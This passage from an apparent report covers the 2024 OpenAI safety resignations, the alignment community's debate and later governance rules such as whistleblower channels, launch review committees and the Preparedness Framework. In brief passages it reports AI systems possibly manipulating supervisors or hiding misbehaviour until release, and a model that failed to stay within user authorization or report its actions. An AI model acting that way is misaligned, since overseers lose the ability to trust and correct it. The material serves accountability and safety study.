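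The signatories doubted that special forms of corporate governance could restrain companies with strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. OpenAI had such an arrangement, a nonprofit board in charge of a commercial company, and that board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive seven months earlier. The four principles do not address how companies train, test or release their models, and the signatories did not ask for more safety researchers or a right to stop a launch.

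OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline met part of the second principle, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organization, and for anonymity that employees could verify.

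### Procedures, testing and security

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She stressed that she had decided independently but shared their concerns. Business Insider quotes her as wanting improvement in decision-making processes, accountability, transparency, documentation, policy enforcement, and how carefully OpenAI used its own technology. She also wanted the company to do more about the effects of AI on inequality, rights and the environment.

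An auditor could investigate much of Krueger's list, including whether the company records the reasons for its decisions and whether staff follow its policies or find ways around them. Krueger did not give examples, so her list does not establish that anything had gone wrong. She was unusual among the departing staff in giving so much attention to harms that do not depend on AGI.

Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, later explained his departure on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. During his three years at OpenAI, he had sometimes asked himself whether it was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Tangermann's *Safety Theater* (2024) reports that he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". In remarks reported by Inquirer's *Former OpenAI employee* (2024), Saunders said that both Apollo 13 and the Titanic met with disaster, but the Apollo crew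 came home because the programme had prepared for failures, whereas the Titanic carried too few lifeboats. He thought OpenAI wanted to change the world but released its systems with priorities "more like a product company", as quoted by Windows Central.

The comparison does not identify what OpenAI had failed to prepare. Saunders was more specific in September, when he appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is the most concrete charge in any of the 2024 statements, and investigators with access to the company's security records could test it.

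He also told the senators that OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in its testing. He said the company's o1 model, announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He argued that rushed tests might miss a dangerous capability in a later, more capable model, though he did not name one that OpenAI had already missed. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years.

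Saunders expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, but he told the senators that he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time. Because every company in the industry had similar reasons to hurry, he wanted Congress to act. He called for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact for them. He also wanted outside experts to test models before and after release and share the results, and he wanted an independent organization to oversee the companies.

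### Departures without a protest

Some prominent people left that year without accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023. Yet he wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The exit agreement Piper described forbade criticism but did not require praise, so his words deserve some weight. He later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

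John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. According to a later report in Fortune (2024), both men wanted to focus more on safe AI. Their decision to do so elsewhere may reflect a judgement on OpenAI, but neither expressed one when he announced his departure. OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking confidential information.

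Brundage's case is more mixed. He had spent six years at OpenAI and advised its executives and board on how to prepare for AGI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), published in October, gives his reasons for going. He wanted to be independent and freer to publish, and having already told the company's leaders what he thought they needed to do, he expected to achieve more from outside. Fortune reported that he complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in his research. Brundage put it more mildly, saying that he had helped write OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but that they had become too much for him.

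Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left open whether the company was on course to be ready in time, which he thought would depend partly on regulation, how difficult safety proved, and how the company's safety and security culture developed.

Brundage was more hopeful about OpenAI's safety culture than Leike had been in May. He welcomed the company's growing investment in "safety culture and processes", the same words Leike had used for what he said the company neglected, and thought recent board appointments were a step in the right direction. He still encouraged most people to work there. The two men had done different jobs, and the company may have changed between May and October. Neither offered evidence such as a safety climate survey,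 which might have shown whether other staff saw an improvement.

Brundage also said that culture mattered so much in frontier AI because regulation settled few of the important decisions, which left them to the people at the company.

When he left, OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy, left soon afterwards because she could no longer see a place for that work at the company. In a farewell message to colleagues, she thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual research but said she was unsettled by some of the past year's changes and the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture. She urged those who stayed to say true things even when they were inconvenient.

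*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August estimate that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. This is one former employee's figure, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and other employees worked on the safety of current models.

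Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them, and he did not claim that the departures were coordinated. Goldman lists Schulman among those who had left and also covers Sutskever. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how much experience OpenAI had lost than to how many people had left in protest.

Salib took the departures as evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety work. He argued that the company was probably the best place in the world to do that work, so people who took the risk seriously would otherwise have stayed. But his examples include Sutskever, who had just expressed confidence in OpenAI, and Cullen O'Keefe, who became research director at an institute for law and AI. People may also leave because they expect to do more good elsewhere, as Brundage did a few months later.

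An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Kokotajlo's claims by telling Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". OpenAI had answered the June letter in the same words. Goldman also mentioned that well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered AGI decades away and the fears about it exaggerated. If they were right, moving people from AGI safety to other work might be sensible. OpenAI could not easily use that defence, because its own leaders said they were building AGI and that it could be extremely dangerous.

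### Five kinds of complaint

The table sorts the main complaints by subject. Several people appear more than once, because they thought that one problem led to another.

| Subject | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Resources | Leike's team sometimes struggled for compute. Saunders said that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling for resources. |
| Authority | Leike could not persuade the leadership to change its priorities. Kokotajlo thought Altman and Brockman were gathering power while people focused on AGI safety lost influence. |
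| Process | Leike said processes had taken second place to products. Gretchen Krueger wanted better decision-making, documentation and policy enforcement. Saunders criticized hurried testing and weak internal security. |
| Incentives | The Right to Warn signatories said companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Saunders said the whole industry had reasons to hurry. Brundage said companies cut corners when they assume that rivals will. |
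| Freedom to speak | The signatories objected to confidentiality agreements and feared retaliation. Kokotajlo said communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. Brundage found the limits on publishing too tight. |

The complaints about authority are the least specific. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes after the board crisis. Leike and Saunders did not describe a launch that safety staff had tried to stop, nor did they ask for a right, like the deck sailor's, to stop one. Their accounts show that safety staff lost arguments about priorities, but not what formal powers those staff had or how often managers overruled them.

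During the year, former staff looked further and further outside the company for a remedy. Leike appealed to his former colleagues in May. The signatories of the June letter asked all advanced AI companies to make promises. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful AI models, to complain that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith". By September, Saunders was asking Congress for new laws. This makes sense if incentives are the underlying problem, since one company's employees can't do much about competition between companies. Kokotajlo thought incentives affected people's opinions too, and told Goldman it was no surprise when staff concluded that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race to AGI.

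Several of these people also said that the technical problem remained unsolved. Leike wrote that researchers urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and he feared that OpenAI was not on course to do so. Campbell asked her colleagues to take seriously that their current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. The Right to Warn signatories listed loss of control among the dangers, but hoped that guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public would make the risks manageable. Krueger's list was about the company's conduct and did not address the technical problem.

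Saunders was the most direct. "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled," he told the senators. He explained that human supervisors train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A more capable system might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide its misbehaviour until the company had released it. The Superalignment team was supposed to find a better method, and he said it had to work things out as it went along. More compute and better procedures would have improved the team's chances, but no manager could have promised success.

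## How alignment researchers responded, 2024–2025

Alignment researchers disagreed about the resignations within days. Some had already given up on OpenAI and took the news as confirmation, while others changed their minds because of it. Over the next year several researchers wrote that good alignment methods would not be enough without institutions that used them well. Most of these writers did not mention the people who had left, and some had held similar views for years.

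### What the Superalignment team was for

The LessWrong thread on the resignations, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, soon turned into an argument about the Superalignment team. One reader called the team safety-washing, advertising safety work to look responsible without letting it affect anything important. The reader thought OpenAI's alignment staff had been powerless to change the company's direction even before they left, and welcomed the resignations because they made this obvious.

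Another reader thought OpenAI had factions with different goals. Sutskever and Leike wanted a Superalignment team, and Altman's side may have wanted one too, or accepted it as a compromise or for the publicity. This reader argued that a company that cared only about its image would have spent the money on advertising and lobbying, because the typical politician had probably never heard of Superalignment. The reader thought safety lost ground because of expected profits, the Microsoft partnership and the outcome of the November 2023 board crisis. The first reader replied that the winning faction sets the company's priorities if it can end the work whenever it likes.

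The two accounts call for different remedies. If the team was only for show, a new team with a new promise would be no better. If it lost a struggle, budgets and board powers matter because they decide such struggles, and another company could arrange them differently. Both accounts fit Leike's statement, and neither reader offered evidence from inside the company that could decide between them.

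### Whether to work inside the companies

Researchers had argued about jobs at AI companies before Leike resigned. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, which readers were discussing by 8 February 2024, warned that alignment methods help companies turn AI into products and that research into dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them. It also argued that managers can order safety researchers to do work they never signed up for and dismiss them if they refuse, and that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers.

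The resignations focused this argument on OpenAI. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, had urged AI companies to study high-reliability organizations. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies. He cited the compute pledge and the exit agreements. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had accused Altman of giving the board false information about the company's safety processes. Arnold had also heard from several former employees, some in private, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

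Arnold thought some people should still work at OpenAI if they had a plan for dealing with its culture and could keep their own judgement while there, but a public job board does not select for such people.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing catastrophe. He wrote that since the previous month's news, the board had listed only OpenAI jobs in information security or directly related to safety, a small share of the company's vacancies. He thought these jobs were worth doing even if safety staff had little political power, and that the world was better off if nobody could steal OpenAI's models.

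Arnold asked how Barnes would recognize a safety job that was not really about safety. He gave the example of an advertised alignment research job that he thought was 60 per cent likely to be mostly about making models more capable. Barnes answered that he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a goal less focused on safety.

However, publications are an uncertain guide to a team's work or influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking drafts for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble with this review avoided some projects. A team could therefore do useful work and publish little of it. Regular publication also didn't mean that a team had a say in launches.

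Others in these discussions argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, that it would hire people who worried less if safety-minded applicants refused, and that each resignation would leave behind a less worried workforce. One commenter replied that a friend had thought hard about working at OpenAI and concluded that the work was good for alignment, but a few months after quitting was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed. The commenter also estimated a less than 5 per cent chance that OpenAI would slow its output by a fifth or more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

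80,000 Hours continued to recommend some jobs at frontier AI companies. Its summer 2024 guidance, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, argued that certain roles might be among the best for reducing risk because so much safety, governance and security work happens there. A later post, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, added that people respect the opinions of former employees, and mentioned an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a Senate committee. On this view, a researcher may do some good by leaving. The post also warned that a serious AI accident could damage the reputation of anyone who had worked at one of these companies.

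The disagreement depends on how much one careful employee can change, which none of these writers measured. A useful test would compare what safety staff recommended before launches with what managers then did, but only the companies have those records.

### Critch's social model

Andrew Critch, a co-author of the ARCHES report, asked a broader question about who uses safety research. On 14 June Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, told technical researchers that no field of AI research is certain to help humanity, and that alignment is no exception. His argument has four main steps:

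1. People can misuse any technical advance. Someone can ask an obedient AI system to help build a dangerous one, and a method for understanding how a model works inside can help a company develop the next model faster.
2. Methods that make AI do what people want also make it more useful, so companies quickly adopt them in their products and their own development tools. Alignment research therefore almost always brings advanced AI closer.
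3. Earlier is not always worse. If developers reach AGI late, a large stock of spare computing power might let it advance very suddenly.
4. Whether a result makes people safer therefore depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Researchers need a *social model*, an explicit account of how companies, governments and others will apply their work.

An AI company is usually the first to receive its researchers' work. A better monitoring tool could reveal a dangerous model before launch, or make managers confident enough to launch sooner. Critch did not say how a company should make that choice. He wrote mainly about what individual researchers should consider, and he admitted that he had no simple method to offer them.

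The first step shows only that a result could do harm, but such a result may still help on average. The second is a claim about how companies behave, and Critch gave no data for it. He relied on fifteen years of watching people discuss catastrophic risk, and said he was confident in his claims but not that he could convince his readers.

One reader disputed this part of Critch's argument. If AI that nobody can steer is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people, the reader argued, then making AI more obedient helps on average, even if it also speeds up development. A researcher who believes this can reasonably work on obedience without studying how companies will use it. The reader thought Critch had described what follows from his own beliefs about AI, rather than an error in other people's reasoning.

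One commenter replied that obedience would not be enough, because people in competitive organizations would use an obedient system to compete harder. Another thought almost no human misuse could be worse than what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, but still expected most futures with controllable AI to end badly, with a few people ruling over everyone else.

A reader suggested that researchers could avoid the difficulty by aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with its user's wishes. Critch answered that flourishing was the goal he most wanted AI to serve. But he held to his main claim, that nobody can adequately check whether a line of purely technical research will help or hinder that goal without a model of how people will use the research. Another commenter imagined an AI system that researches human values for itself and reaches the same answer whoever built it. The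 builder would then matter much less, though the commenter conceded that this required strong assumptions about human values.

The discussion touched on safety culture once. One reader thought technical work that strengthens it was generally very positive, such as demonstrations that alarm people and tests for dangerous capabilities. Another replied that such work helps because its results are public, and that a questionable company that kept the same findings to itself might use them to get around a model's safeguards. The reply supports Critch's point, since the technical content is the same in both cases and only the institution differs.

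### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman leads a technical safety group at Anthropic. In *The Checklist*, published on 3 September 2024, he set out what he thought Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve as AI approached and then passed the ability to do any job people can do remotely. He wrote that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of his main points. Much of the list is technical, but several items describe the kind of organization that could use the research.

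Anthropic already had a frontier safety framework, a published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under the policy at the time, the company would stop releasing or enlarging its models if it could not show that it had reduced the risk enough. Bowman proposed testing such a policy by imagining that another company adopted it and put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to outsiders. He called this the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who does not share those worries.

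Yudkowsky had thought that a project's safety depended on whether a few people truly understood the danger. Bowman wanted rules that would work without such people. He compared these rules to a common cybersecurity standard, which gives a company some real protection even if its managers do not expect an attack.

For the most capable models, Bowman did not think a company could list every necessary test in advance. It would instead prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. He wanted researchers to draft several such cases early and choose projects that would fill the gaps in them. Anthropic would then examine each case in what risk managers call three lines of defence:

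- The safety teams do the research and build the safeguards.
- Separate compliance and stress-testing teams look for mistakes in the main safety claims, and must also approve important discretionary decisions.
- The board signs off on high-stakes decisions such as launching a new frontier model, with support from outside partners and from a trust that controls the company.

The separate teams resemble the independent internal units that the INSAG-4 panel looked for in nuclear organizations. Bowman recognized that the teams had to stay close enough to the daily work to understand it without becoming major contributors to what they judged. He did not explain what would happen if they refused approval but the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

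He doubted that the board's judgement alone would satisfy outsiders. He thought the obvious solution was for the company to promise to accept the decisions of independent organizations, possibly including government bodies, once competent ones existed. He called the lack of such organizations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address, because a company cannot reasonably set up the organization that will judge it.

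Bowman also asked Anthropic to prepare for a pause with no guaranteed end, which might force it to cancel major launches. Preparation could make such a pause a recoverable setback rather than "a fatal blow to our finances and morale". Arnold had given the same warning about morale in 2023. But Bowman also worried about unnecessary pauses, since rules that were far too strict would cost the company a great deal and damage its credibility. The Navy tolerates false alarms on its flight decks because they delay work by only minutes, but a false alarm at an AI company might delay it by months.

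The plan also creates production pressure. Bowman called staying close to the frontier of AI development "perhaps our top priority" for the early period, subject to strict safety limits, because he thought safety researchers needed the newest models. Hendrycks and colleagues had complained in 2023 that Anthropic's commercial work added to the competition the company feared. Bowman answered that a demonstrably safe company at the frontier can prove to its rivals that safety is practical. But if the company falls behind commercially, its managers have a reason to relax the safety limits.

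Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, raised two objections in the comments on Bowman's plan. He thought Anthropic would need protection against the most determined attacks by foreign states as soon as AI could greatly speed up AI research, which was earlier than Bowman proposed. He also thought the plan lacked a clear ending. Bowman hoped that governments and other legitimate institutions would be making the major decisions by the time AI was far more capable than people. Greenblatt replied that officials would probably ask today's experts what to do, so the experts needed a proper answer.

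The checklist includes many tasks for managers and formal reviewers, but it does not cover much of what safety-culture researchers study. Bowman did not discuss how Anthropic should learn from near misses, whether junior staff could stop a dangerous training run, or how managers should treat someone who reports an honest mistake.

### A never-ending institutional challenge

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper came closest to the system-safety critics in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). The essay cited Khlaaf, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, and opened with a quotation from Dobbe and two colleagues. Casper thought the field spent too much of its effort on alignment, partly because most of its members were technical people who had learned to solve well-defined technical problems, and partly because AI companies benefited when everyone feared the AI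 more than the businesses that owned it.

Casper argued that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe can come from the combined effects of many systems and institutions, and if whoever controls AI is reliably well-meaning and responsible. He expected the technology to spread, as earlier technologies had, so he thought some of its developers would almost certainly be malicious or reckless. Better alignment would then help them use AI for harm.

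Casper compared AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved what he called the nuclear alignment problem, since reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. But the danger of nuclear war remains, for institutional reasons. He therefore wanted the field to concentrate on making governments more capable, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

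Casper also thought, based on the history of engineering disasters, that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their time. Hindsight weakens this evidence, as it does Reason's account of Barings. Decades of technical safety work also helped make reactors reliable, and Casper agreed that such work was valuable.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that almost nobody held the view Casper was criticizing. Practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competition "all the time these days". He agreed that alignment was not sufficient but insisted that it was necessary, because without it people would spread a profitable recipe for making ever more powerful systems that did not care whether humans lived or died. Casper replied that many researchers acted as though technical work were sufficient,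 whatever they said, and that current alignment methods were more likely than not good enough already. That reply revealed a larger disagreement than the essay had, and Byrnes told Casper he should have written two separate posts.

Byrnes compared the field with biological laboratories. He thought one group should invent strict containment methods and make them cheap and easy to use, a second should persuade laboratories to adopt them, and a third should try to stop the most dangerous experiments. In his view, the fact that a laboratory ignores good methods is no reason to stop inventing them. Casper accepted this, but said he was writing for the frontier companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

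Another commenter wished that AI development had the culture of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover built. Casper himself said little about culture inside the companies, and most of the institutions he discussed would check the companies from outside.

### Three answers to the critics

Critch and Arnold thought organizational conditions decide whether technical work does any good. This was close to the system-safety critics' central point, since Critch said much the same about research results as Narayanan and Kapoor had said about models. Dobbe would still have wanted definite limits and someone to enforce each one, and Critch gave no comparable procedure for building a social model. To trust OpenAI again, Arnold wanted its leaders to admit what went wrong, hold Altman accountable, and let evidence about catastrophic risk change their plans, but these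 conditions do not amount to a system of control.

Other researchers, including Byrnes, maintained that no culture, however good, can replace a technical solution. Byrnes still wanted governance work to continue alongside technical research. One of Casper's readers went further and expected the technical problem to dominate, because AI much smarter than people would transform the institutions Casper wanted to strengthen. This group conceded less to the critics, though Byrnes granted that good methods are useless if companies do not adopt them, and Cullen had already accepted that some safeguards belong outside the model.

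A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog extends the concession, probably unintentionally. It ranks understanding whether alignment has worked among the most important research problems in the world, but predicts that researchers are unlikely to solve it adequately in time and even less likely to know whether they have. If so, somebody at the company will have to decide whether to use a powerful model before the evidence is complete. That makes the critics' questions about who decides, on what grounds and under whose supervision more pressing.

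David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, most clearly represents a third view, that competition will override a company's good intentions and that rules must come from outside. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he described the danger of human extinction as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit. He imagined a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but the developer bears only a tiny share of the risk.

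Krueger added that partial success at alignment can make matters worse, which he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that rarely does what people want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and companies want to deploy it, although they still do not understand how it works and cannot fully trust it. If he is right, technical progress on alignment increases production pressure while the problem remains partly solved.

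Casper shared this preference for outside checks, and Saunders had asked Congress for them. They conceded the most to the critics, who had always treated law as one of several forms of control. But a regulator who sets a limit still needs people inside the company to notice violations and report them honestly, and neither Casper nor Krueger paid much attention to how that would happen. Arnold doubted that outside rules would be enough for OpenAI, because he thought it was too hard to specify in advance what mattered for preventing catastrophe.

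### Whether the departures changed the argument

The order of events suggests that the departures had some influence, but the texts support this less. The table covers the main ones whose grounds are clear.

| Text | Date | Reference to the departures | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* | By 8 February 2024 | None; earlier than Leike's resignation | Commercial pressure on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
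| Critch | 14 June 2024 | None | Fifteen years of debate about catastrophic risk |
| Raemon | 3 July 2024 | Cites Leike and Kokotajlo | Exit agreements, the compute pledge, Toner's account of the board |
| *The Checklist* | 3 September 2024 | None | Anthropic's existing policy and discussions among its staff |
| Casper | 2025 | None | System-safety critics and the history of technology |

Critch mentioned in passing that he was unhappy with OpenAI's "governance issues" and with Altman's plans to vastly expand computing power. He may have had the resignations partly in mind. But he had been writing since 2020 about how institutions might jointly control AI, and Arnold had written about high reliability in 2022. The departures gave both men an occasion to raise concerns they already had, and gave Arnold new evidence for his. Bowman built on a policy that Anthropic had adopted before Leike resigned.

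The November 2023 board crisis, six months before Leike left, is the most obvious alternative cause. In the LessWrong thread, the reader who called Superalignment safety-washing had based that conclusion mainly on the board crisis, OpenAI's commercial enthusiasm and its plans to produce chips, and only slightly on Kokotajlo's resignation. Another reader had been unsure until Sutskever and Leike resigned, and said their departure was a significant reason to think worse of OpenAI.

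The job board is the best example of a practical change. Barnes wrote that, because of the news and his reduced confidence in OpenAI, it had stopped listing the company's jobs with a looser connection to safety. The change cannot be attributed to the resignations alone, because the news of those weeks also included the exit agreements and Toner's account of the board.

Byrnes gave Casper a list of signs that the field had already moved towards governance. MIRI had turned from technical alignment to governance, and Christiano's alignment organization had produced METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. He thought Open Philanthropy was probably spending as much on governance and public outreach as on technical alignment, and guessed that 80,000 Hours divided its recommendations about evenly between the two, but admitted that he did not know either ratio. He gave no dates, so it is unclear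 from his list whether the shift began before or after May 2024.

Funding figures also do not show whether attention shifted toward organizations. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. That total combines technical and other work, and the period starts four months before Leike resigned. A count of posts about organizations would be hard to interpret because the whole field was growing. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, so writing on almost every subject has probably increased. Measuring a shift would require the share of posts, papers or grants concerned with organizations, month by month from before November 2023.

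Even that share may not reflect the whole change. One technical researcher told Casper that he agreed with much of the essay and gave almost all his donations to AI governance, but did technical work because he was better at it. He had the impression, though he wasn't very confident, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position.

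## New company rules, codes and laws, 2024–2026

OpenAI began to change its contracts within days of the dispute over its exit agreements. Over the next two years, companies and governments adopted written rules in response to many of the complaints made in 2024. Most of these rules protect employees who raise concerns or specify who will hear them. Very few let anyone stop a launch, and outsiders know of only a handful of attempts to do so.

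### Permission to speak

In late May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential, but those it had released could now criticize its management without risking their equity.

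Saunders would not explain his resignation in February 2024 but testified to the Senate that September. This suggests that the new terms mattered, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

Current employees could also lose their jobs for raising concerns. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected violation of the framework, or a concern about how the company applies it, through a separate policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct any violation it confirms. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the recommendations of the company's safety advisers, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details. This access could make the reporting channel more useful, because a researcher could report that a model had launched without the stronger safeguards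 the advisers wanted.

Anthropic made similar promises in the October 2024 version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to let reports about the officer's own conduct go to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clauses existed, both of which OpenAI's exit papers had forbidden.

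Both channels mainly concern breaches of the company's own policy. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous but cannot show that it breaks the policy has a weaker case. Outsiders also cannot tell from a channel's existence whether staff trust it or whether a report has ever changed a manager's mind.

### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike's statement. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that Altman's place on it might attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms. The other members were board chair Bret Taylor and directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, so it could not hold back a model by itself.

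The board changed the committee in September 2024, as OpenAI described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined D'Angelo and Seligman as a member. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee would oversee launches and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It would also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, which gave those teams access to directors who could delay a launch. OpenAI did not give staff the right to demand a delay themselves.

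A year later, the committee gained some legal backing. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. When the corporation's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the corporation, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all the corporation's board meetings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. These agreements address the complaint about incentives more directly than OpenAI's earlier promises did, and state officials can enforce them.

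In an interview soon after the agreements, Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so. In 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

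Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that one of these new bodies has affected launches. He was describing his own committee's work, but he did so in court, and the campaign that repeated his account had no wish to make OpenAI look good. The campaign pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The committee could have held up a dangerous model for months, or a harmless one for a few days while staff finished paperwork. The company apparently agreed each time, so it is also unclear what would happen if Altman refused.

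The Not For Private Gain campaign doubted that the committee could supervise OpenAI properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so after ten months. Instead, it had appointed two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced, but the campaign is right that the power to delay launches is of little use if the committee learns of problems too late. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to the committee.

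In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's remark that the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI thus held the model back despite a commercially useful improvement. Jain's explanation shows that a safety standard affected the decision, but it does not establish whether the committee, the chief executive or the safety staff made it.

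### Who recommends and who decides

The committee oversees launches from the board. Inside the company, the Preparedness Framework gives the first judgement to a Safety Advisory Group. A major new model goes through several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and submit the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The advisory group judges whether the model has reached a "High" level, at which it could significantly increase existing dangers, or a "Critical" level, at which it could create new ones. The group can ask for deeper tests, including tests by outside experts.
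3. For a model that has reached either level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

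The chief executive can also decide without the advisory group. OpenAI stated that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who objects too often may not get a second term. The group should also try to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

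These arrangements give safety experts a hearing but no veto. Someone in Leike's position would still benefit, because OpenAI must document the group's decision and its reasons, and directors can ask to see them. The group also resembles the internal safety units that the INSAG-4 panel wanted nuclear organizations to have, though members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment are less independent than the panel intended. OpenAI could reasonably reply that one person should be accountable for a launch, and that advisers with a veto but no responsibility for the product might block too much. The arrangement still depends on directors hearing about a serious disagreement in time to act.

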